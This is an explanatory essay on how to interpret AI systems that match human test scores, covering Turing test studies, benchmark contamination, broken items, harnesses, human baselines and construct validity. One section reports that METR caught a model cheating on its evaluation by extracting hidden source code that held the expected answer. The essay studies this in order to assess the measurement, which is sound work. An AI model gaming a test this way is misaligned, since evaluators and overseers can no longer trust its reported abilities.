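# Interpreting human-level AI test results: when to doubt the test and when to revise estimates of machine or human intelligence

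## What a human-level test score forces us to decide

Researchers often measure artificial intelligence (AI) by giving a computer system and a group of people the same test. The test is usually meant to measure a broad ability, such as reasoning, understanding or the capacity to learn. When the system's score reaches the human level, observers have to decide what the score shows, and they regularly disagree. Some doubt that the score is accurate, and others doubt that the test measures the ability. Some conclude that the machine has the ability, and others that the ability is less demanding than they had thought.

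The best-known test of this sort comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 testing whether a machine could imitate a person in conversation. In its three-party form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran this test with nearly 500 participants. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in about 23% of its games.

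Whether such a figure is a pass depends on the human baseline, which is the score a specified group of people get on the same test under specified conditions. In the three-party game the baseline is 50%, because a machine would win half the time if judges could not tell it from a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with a different baseline, in which each judge talked to a single partner. Judges took real people for human in 66% of games but took GPT-4, an older model, for human in 49.7% at best, so GPT-4 fell short.

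Most tests of AI are now benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems with one another and with people. One example is ARC-AGI-3, the subject of ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, and its scoring depends partly on how many moves a player needs. The Turing test has no fixed questions and is a benchmark only in a loose sense, but passing either test raises the same difficulty.

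People have made incompatible claims about machines that pass Turing's test. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argued that the San Diego experiment had serious flaws. Bergen, who helped to run it, accepts the result but says that it "forces us to rethink what it measures". Four other researchers at his university, Chen, Belkin, Danks and Leon Bergen (a different Bergen), think current language models already have the kind of general intelligence humans have. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 that Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings" (quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*).

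### Four claims that cannot all be true

The disagreement is easier to follow if we list the claims behind it. Let T be the test, S the system, and A the ability the test's makers want to measure (for a driving test, safe driving).

1. Whoever passes test T has ability A to the human degree.
2. System S passed T.
3. S lacks A to that degree.
4. A is as demanding as people believed.

Claims 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true. If passing guarantees the ability and the system passed, then the system has the ability, which claim 3 denies. Accepting any two of the claims therefore means rejecting the third.

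Claim 4 plays no part in that contradiction, so giving it up alone does not remove the contradiction. But confidence in claim 3 often rests on claim 4. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor who spoke at the same Royal Society meeting, dismissed the Turing test on the ground that language models are "just sequence prediction machines". That shows the models lack intelligence only if intelligence requires more than sequence prediction can supply, which is a belief about how demanding the ability is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disputes this belief. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas thinks a system must acquire considerable knowledge of the world to predict the next word well. If he is right, describing how a model works is not enough to show what it lacks. Claim 3 can still have other support, such as the system's failure on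 a different test of the same ability.

Four responses follow.

Someone who is sure of claims 1 and 3 has to **deny the score** and conclude that the system did not really pass. Rahimov and colleagues come close to this position. They think a machine that stayed indistinguishable from people through long, varied and complex conversations would give robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world, but they deny that the San Diego games were such a test. The games lasted five minutes, with a median of about eight messages. Participants switched between judging and answering, and earned no bonus for a correct verdict.

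To show that conditions matter, Rahimov and colleagues tested one model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. When the model was told to pose as a person, 18 of 41 participants recognised it in a two-minute chat with a single partner, and 22 of 31 did in a five-minute test with two partners, a short quiz on the rules and a bonus. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model is far smaller than GPT-4.5 and the two tests differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference helped the judges. According to the university, models also passed as human in the San Diego researchers' replication with 15-minute conversations.

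A smaller replication, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result. The researchers ran 36 games in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which met the preregistered criterion for a pass. But with only 36 games, judges who could spot the machine six times in ten would still do this badly about one time in five.

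**Deny the test.** Someone who accepts the pass but is still convinced the machine lacks the ability has to give up claim 1. They doubt the test's validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability. A mathematics exam in a language the pupil barely reads has poor validity, because a low mark may reflect weak reading rather than weak mathematics.

The San Diego experiment provides some evidence for this doubt. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a "persona" prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular character and writing style, but only 36% without it. The prompt changed how the model came across without improving its reasoning, yet its win rate roughly doubled. Benjamin Bergen thinks the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The 2023 experiment fits this interpretation, since its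 judges relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%).

However, a person who did not know what the game required might also play it badly, and the prompt may only have told the model how to use abilities it already had. Claim 1 is also only that passing is sufficient for having the ability. Refuting it requires a system that passes and plainly lacks the ability, and the obvious candidate, ELIZA, did not pass. The persona result shows that manner affects the score, but not that manner is enough to pass.

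**Crediting the machine** means giving up claim 3 and accepting that the system has the ability. Erika Johnson, reporting for the University of California on the argument by Chen and his co-authors, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test covers. The next is gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make either. The four researchers hold that leading models meet the first two. Because even these defenders of machine intelligence rely on more than conversation, they give the Turing test by itself less support than their conclusion might suggest.

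How much we credit the machine with also depends on which ability A stands for. If A is the skill of passing for a person in a short typed chat, claim 1 is close to a truism and GPT-4.5 has the skill. Jones credits the models with a similar skill when he calls the test a game about lying and says they seem to be very good at it. If A is general intelligence, claim 1 is a bold hypothesis. The same person can therefore consistently credit the machine with one ability and reject the test as a measure of another.

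**Another response is to lower the estimate of the ability or of people.** This means rejecting claim 4, and usually claim 3 as well. On this view, the machine has the ability, but the ability requires less than people assumed, in machines and humans alike. Five minutes of small talk, for example, never took much thought from anyone. A program that composed convincing music led the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter towards a similar worry. Unlike crediting the machine, this response lowers the value placed on the ability and leaves the machine looking no more impressive than before.

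Wendy Hall's remark is a mixed case because she lowers the estimate of people only as judges, saying they are easy to fool. The Royal Society meeting concluded from this that the test had become meaningless, which gives up claim 1. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) lists the complaint that Turing overestimated people among six common criticisms and argues that a close reading of the 1950 paper refutes it. This defends Turing's reasoning, but experiments are still needed to determine how easily people mistake a program for a person.

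### The same conditional, opposite conclusions

Suppose everybody accepts the score. Someone who credits the machine and someone who rejects the test can then agree that if passing test T is sufficient for A, machine S has A. The first person accepts that passing T is sufficient and concludes that S has A. The second denies that S has A and concludes that passing T is not sufficient.

- T is sufficient for A, and S passed. So S has A.
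- S lacks A, and S passed. So T is not sufficient for A.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Logicians call the first pattern *modus ponens* and the second *modus tollens*. They share the same conditional and differ only in the premise each adds to it, and we cannot tell by logic alone which added premise to trust.

Many people had treated chess as a proxy for thinking before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess then became less important in discussions of intelligence, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. People could instead have kept the proxy and concluded that Deep Blue thinks. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* quotes a 2024 essay, written before GPT-4.5's result, in which the computer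 scientist Melanie Mitchell says that fluent language, like chess, is "not conclusive proof of general intelligence".

To choose between the two arguments, we can compare the evidence for each one's added premise, leaving the score aside. Someone may have good evidence that people who do well on T also have A, and that there is no easier way to get a high score. Or someone may have watched S fail at simple tasks that anyone with A can do. Rejecting the test is reasonable if the evidence from S's failures is much stronger, but if the evidence for the test is much stronger, rejecting it discards what may be the best evidence available. In practice, people hold each of the four claims with more or less confidence, and a pass can lower their confidence in several of them at once.

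Neither argument is useful if applied to every test result. People who reject every test that a machine passes, a tendency known as the AI effect, can learn nothing from testing machines. But if we never questioned a test, we would have to conclude that a pocket calculator understands mathematics because it scores full marks in arithmetic.

### Leakey's choice, and disputes about words

The classic short statement of the problem is the palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey's reply to news that a chimpanzee had made a tool. In an 1875 speech quoted in the Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever*, Colonel A. Lane Fox, the president of the Anthropological Institute, had called the conception of man as the tool-making animal "clear, defined, and unassailable". In 1960 the primatologist Jane Goodall, who worked for Leakey, watched a chimpanzee in Tanzania push a blade of grass into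 a termite mound and draw it out covered with insects. She also saw him strip the leaves from a twig before fishing with it, which National Geographic treats as tool-making as well as tool use. She telegraphed the news to Leakey, who replied, in the wording of the Jane Goodall Institute's *Leakey and Goodall*, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans."

Leakey's three options match the contradiction among claims 1, 2 and 3. Tool-making is the test, and being human is what it is supposed to establish. If we redefine "tool" to exclude a stripped twig, the chimpanzee never passed. If we redefine "man", making tools is not sufficient for being human. If we accept chimpanzees as human, we credit the chimpanzee with what the test was supposed to establish. Leakey offered no separate option for lowering our estimate of people, but redefining "man" can involve doing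 so. We could choose a different mark of humanity, such as language, and think as highly of human beings as before, or we could conclude that less sets them apart than anyone had supposed.

Leakey later leaned towards giving up the criterion. Long's 1965 newspaper report, *Fresh Theory On Man*, describes him telling colleagues in Chicago that the idea of primitive man as a toolmaker "doesn't work any more". The point was useful to him because he believed that three manlike species had lived in the same area. If chimpanzees make tools, then stone tools lying near a fossil do not show that its species made them. Other anthropologists at the meeting disagreed, and one insisted that studying tools was still necessary.

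The parallel with AI has a limit. Two of Leakey's options change the meaning of a word, but redefining "man" does not change how intelligent chimpanzees are. Once "reason" has a settled meaning, whether a language model can reason is a question of fact that a new definition cannot answer.

Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, depends both on what it can do and on how the term is defined. The term refers roughly to a system with the breadth of human ability. Breadth is different from skill level. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas therefore dates AGI to those first models. OpenAI's charter has a much stricter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI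 tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system that did most paid work better than people, but needed far more practice to learn it, would meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. In September 2026 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had surpassed its human baseline for efficiency, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

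The choice of definition can have contractual consequences. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. Under the agreement the two companies revised in October 2025, a panel of independent experts must verify any such declaration. Scientific American asked how those experts will decide.

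## Whether the score itself can be trusted

Denying the score is the least demanding of the four responses, because it requires no change in beliefs about the ability or the machine. Someone who doubts a reported pass only has to find a fault in the testing. The system may have seen the answers beforehand or cheated, the items may be broken, the software around the system may have distorted the result, or the human baseline may be wrong. Some of these faults raise a score and others lower it, so looking for them can also turn a reported failure into a pass. The best-documented cases come from coding and mathematics benchmarks, which researchers use mainly to compare systems with one another, but the same faults can spoil a comparison with people.

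### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark's items come from public sources. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system has to write a code change that fixes the problem, and it succeeds if the change passes tests it cannot see. The original human fixes are public, and many developers train their models on the same projects.

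OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the human fix, then had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the model being tested. In the worst cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. It reports that all three models could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

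This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is more direct evidence of an effect on scores. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

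Testers can also check for contamination, which normally makes a score too high, by comparing results on old and new items. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams, which suggests that those exams were easier, but models did worse on them. Contamination would explain this, since the 2024 exams had been available for longer. However, the two groups of contestants may also have differed.

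### Broken items

An item is broken if a right answer can count as wrong or a wrong answer as right. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

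Because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500, so if none of them can be solved honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best system had already scored 80.9%. A score above 84% would suggest contamination, because a system that remembers the original fix can supply details that nobody could work out from the description. Since flawed tasks lower scores and contamination raises them, the two can partly cancel out and produce a plausible score that measures very little.

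OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, while human engineers found 249. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not catch faults the filter had missed.

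The faults in SWE-bench Pro can make scores too low or too high. Strict tests and vague instructions hide ability, but some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Inadequate checking was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A system that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored between 66% and 73%, depending on whose count we use. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so it must have included some broken tasks.

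Scores rose when the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the set and has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026 a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came top, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

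A wrong answer key penalises whoever solves the problem correctly. If it lowers every system's score by about the same number of points, their ranking stays the same, but each system's measured distance from a human baseline changes unless the people worked on the same faulty items.

### Cheating by the system

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says a model cheats when it does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. This differs from a shortcut, which need not break any rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed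 the expected answer.

METR worked out three time horizons from the data it had collected:

- Counting cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes credits it with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, because a model that finds the answer key might also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

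Any cheating that METR missed would make the 11.3-hour figure too high. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the testers' own choices may be part of the problem. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

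### The choice of harness

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls its memory, tools and number of attempts. A restrictive harness can make a model score below its ability. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation raised its limit on tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. Technical failures can also lower scores. When xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems, and these interrupted problems generally counted as wrong.

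A more capable harness can raise a score. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's FrontierMath results may have differed from its own because OpenAI used a more powerful harness or more computing, though the two also tested on different sets of problems. Changing the harness can also make scores from different dates harder to compare. Epoch AI warns in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date may be partly due to the new harness.

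The simplest check is to run one model in two harnesses, the software used to run the model on a test. ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra and got very different scores. Testers can also try to reproduce a published result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes doing this for GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's reported figures to check its own setup. A powerful harness is a problem only when people credit the model alone for a score that the model and its software achieved together.

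### A reported failure: "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Apple study became the centre of a dispute about whether faulty testing had hidden what the models could do. Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

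In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the testing was at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions also exceeded the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, 13 disks need roughly 82,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials. Claude Opus wrote most of the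 comment, and Lawsen later corrected an error in its token calculations.

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But they kept their main conclusion, because most of the failures came earlier. Models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. With eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, they typically made their first error around move 40 of 255, far short of any output limit. Lawsen argues that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, which would explain an incomplete list but not a wrong move in the middle. Asking for a program, as he did, also tested a different ability, since a model may reproduce a well-known program from its training data without being able to carry out the steps reliably.

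Later experiments support both sides in part. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of River Crossing, and it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. Those large puzzles were easy because they used a four-person boat, which lets one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It also failed the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, even when it could give its solution in short stages. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse. The output limit is therefore not the main reason for the Tower of Hanoi failures.

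Researchers still disagree about what those failures mean. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds the same collapse but attributes it to small random errors that accumulate, rather than to a failure of reasoning. Someone who gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without an error about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. However, a constant error rate does not fit every result. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

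*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. This does not show that a single model could do the same. The difficulty at which models fail also varies. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely at the fourth level of the puzzle.

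### The human baseline

Testers may recruit people without the relevant skills, pay them too little to make an effort, or give them less time than the task needs. Each of these lowers the human baseline and makes it easier for a system to pass, while testing only experts raises the baseline. The baseline also depends on how testers summarise the results. Suppose five people score 0, 0, 40, 80 and 90. The median of all five is 40, but the median of the three who solved anything is 80. A system that scores 60 would pass if testers used the first median and fail if they used the second.

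Readers can detect these problems only if the testers describe what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that testers report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. It also recommends that testers justify any summary of human scores that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

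GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much the comparison group can matter. In 2023 OpenAI announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated exam for US lawyers. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, argued in 2024 that this percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before. He estimated that the same score would put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and about the 48th percentile of those who passed.

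### What a rerun can settle

Testers can check most of these doubts. If contamination produced a pass, the score should fall on new, unpublished items of the same difficulty. If wrong answer keys held a score down, it should rise after correction, as it did on FrontierMath. If the human baseline was too low, a properly recruited group with enough time should do better. Denying the score is therefore the easiest response to settle by experiment, but it can last only until the system passes again on uncontaminated items, without cheating and against a well-described group of people. After that, anyone who still denies that the system has the ability must find fault with the test itself.

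A clean rerun is not always possible immediately. OpenAI withdrew its support for its replacement for SWE-bench Verified after less than five months, and METR would need long tasks on which the model does not cheat. Until a sound replacement exists, a serious fault in a test is a reason to set the score aside, but it does not show that the system lacks the ability, because a faulty test is poor evidence either way.

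## Whether a test measures the same thing in machines as in people

A sound score can still come from a test that does not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Even a test that has long worked well for people in schools or clinics can work badly for machines.

### How a score gets its meaning

Nobody can check a reasoning test against reasoning itself, the way we can check a thermometer against boiling water. Psychologists call such abilities constructs because they infer them from behaviour and never observe them directly. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how a test of a construct could still be valid. A theory relates the ability to other abilities and to observable behaviour, and they called these relations a nomological network. The network predicts how test scores should relate to other measurements. The more of these predictions hold, the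 better the test's construct validity.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) applies this idea to reasoning in language models. A network borrowed from human psychology predicts that models with high reasoning scores will also score high on working memory, while their emotional intelligence scores should be roughly unrelated to their reasoning scores. Two independently made benchmarks for the same narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, should agree. If a company uses reasoning scores to pick a model for filling in tax forms, those scores should predict how well models do that job. When one of these predictions fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark designers have only begun to adopt the standards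 of psychological testing.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". On his causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models. Researchers who study the models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and know far less about how reasoning as a whole works. The network account does not require knowledge of such mechanisms, but it can establish only that a model's scores follow the pattern expected of reasoning scores, not that something inside the model reasons.

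A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. For example, a reasoning test made up entirely of number sequences leaves out logic and planning. A test can also reward something other than that ability, as puzzles about cricket would reward knowing the rules of cricket. These faults need not matter much among the people a test was made for. If everyone taking the test knows cricket, the puzzles are fair, and if people who are good at sequences are usually good at logic too, their sequence scores also indicate their skill at logic. These conditions may not hold for a machine.

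Many benchmark developers publish no evidence that their tests measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that they found that 53.4% presented any evidence of this kind, called construct validity, and that 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. About 207 benchmarks therefore presented no evidence of validity. Some of these may be good tests, but anyone who cites a pass on one has to show independently that the score reflects the ability.

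### The same total from different answers

To compare a machine with people, we also need the test to work the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. An item satisfies it if

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

The left side is the probability that a test-taker of known ability and group gives a particular answer, and the right side is the same probability when only ability is known. If the two sides are equal, a person and a machine of equal ability are equally likely to give that answer. The groups' average scores may still differ, as long as the difference comes from ability.

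Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice items, and the wording of half of them contains a cue to the right answer, such as the right option usually being the longest. People don't notice the cue, but the machine has learned to use it.

| | 50 items with the cue | 50 items without it | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Machine | 95% | 41% | 68% |

The machine passes because its total of 68% matches the people's. But if people at every level of ability do equally well on the two halves, a person who gets 95% of the cued items will also get about 95% of the rest. No level of ability would then lead a person to get 95% of one half and 41% of the other, as the machine did. Invariance therefore fails whatever the machine's true ability is, and the shared total does not show that the machine and the people are equally able.

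If the cue lets the machine skip the reasoning, the 41% on items without the cue better reflects the machine's ability. But some irrelevant feature of those items, such as an awkward layout, might be lowering its score. Testers could find out by writing each item in two versions that differ only in the cue.

They could do so only if they already suspected a cue. Someone who saw only the totals would find nothing wrong. If all 100 items contained the cue, the machine would score 95%, well above people, and even a complete record of its answers would show no difference between the two halves of the test. A test's own results can expose a failure of invariance only when the gap between machines and people is larger on some items than on others.

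### Why one score supports wide conclusions about a person

Employers and schools can draw broad conclusions from short tests because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have known this since Charles Spearman's work of 1904. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben uses as his model network, arranges mental abilities in three layers: narrow tasks such as completing a sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning or processing speed, and a single general factor at the top. Psychologists still dispute what the general factor is, but most accept it as a fair description of how test scores correlate.

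The correlations are an empirical finding about people and could have turned out otherwise. Freiesleben acknowledges that applying the same theory to language models assumes that the pattern holds in a very different kind of system. He still recommends starting from the human theory, because readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the developers intended. But he expects that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities than to a person's.

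Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes leading models as "jagged", meaning that they reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. An examiner who saw that combination in a person would be surprised enough to recheck the results. If it is common in machines, a high reasoning score is a poor basis for predicting a machine's memory.

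### What correlations between benchmarks show

Researchers can measure whether abilities go together in machines. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the answers of 53 models to 56 benchmarks. Seventeen cover capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers say they measure. They then set aside four benchmarks that no longer distinguished between models and four that gave unreliable rankings because of answer formatting. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed.

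If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities and the benchmarks measure them well, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not, and only summarisation was clearly distinct from the other capabilities.

Desai and colleagues checked this against the answers to individual items, using a standard model from psychological testing:

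P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The models' abilities therefore differed no more between a reasoning test and a knowledge test than between two reasoning tests.

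The method can detect when two benchmarks measure different things. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for turning down harmless ones. For pairs with one of each, modelling separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, several times as much as for the capability pairs. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, and vice versa.

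Zhu analyzed newer models, using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It covered 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, 96 of which had a score on every benchmark. A configuration is one model at one setting, so some models appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, and Zhu tested whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that the academic ones miss. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

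Zhu got a different answer from a prediction test, which hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. It also appeared for most of the academic benchmarks, so it is not specific to economic ability. It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. There seems to be some structure beyond a single general score, but the leaderboard data show it only faintly.

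One reading of these high correlations is that the benchmarks fail to separate the abilities they are named after. In support of this, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled one another more than benchmarks for the same concept did. For example, BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, may instead reward reasoning ability. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

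The other reading is that the benchmarks are sound and models have a general factor, much as people do. Zhu cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 models and twelve tests, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and higher scores on the general factor for larger models. We don't conclude from Spearman's correlations that vocabulary and arithmetic tests measure the same thing in people, so we shouldn't conclude from correlations alone that different benchmarks measure the same thing in machines. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for a general ability that could drive scores on many benchmarks at once.

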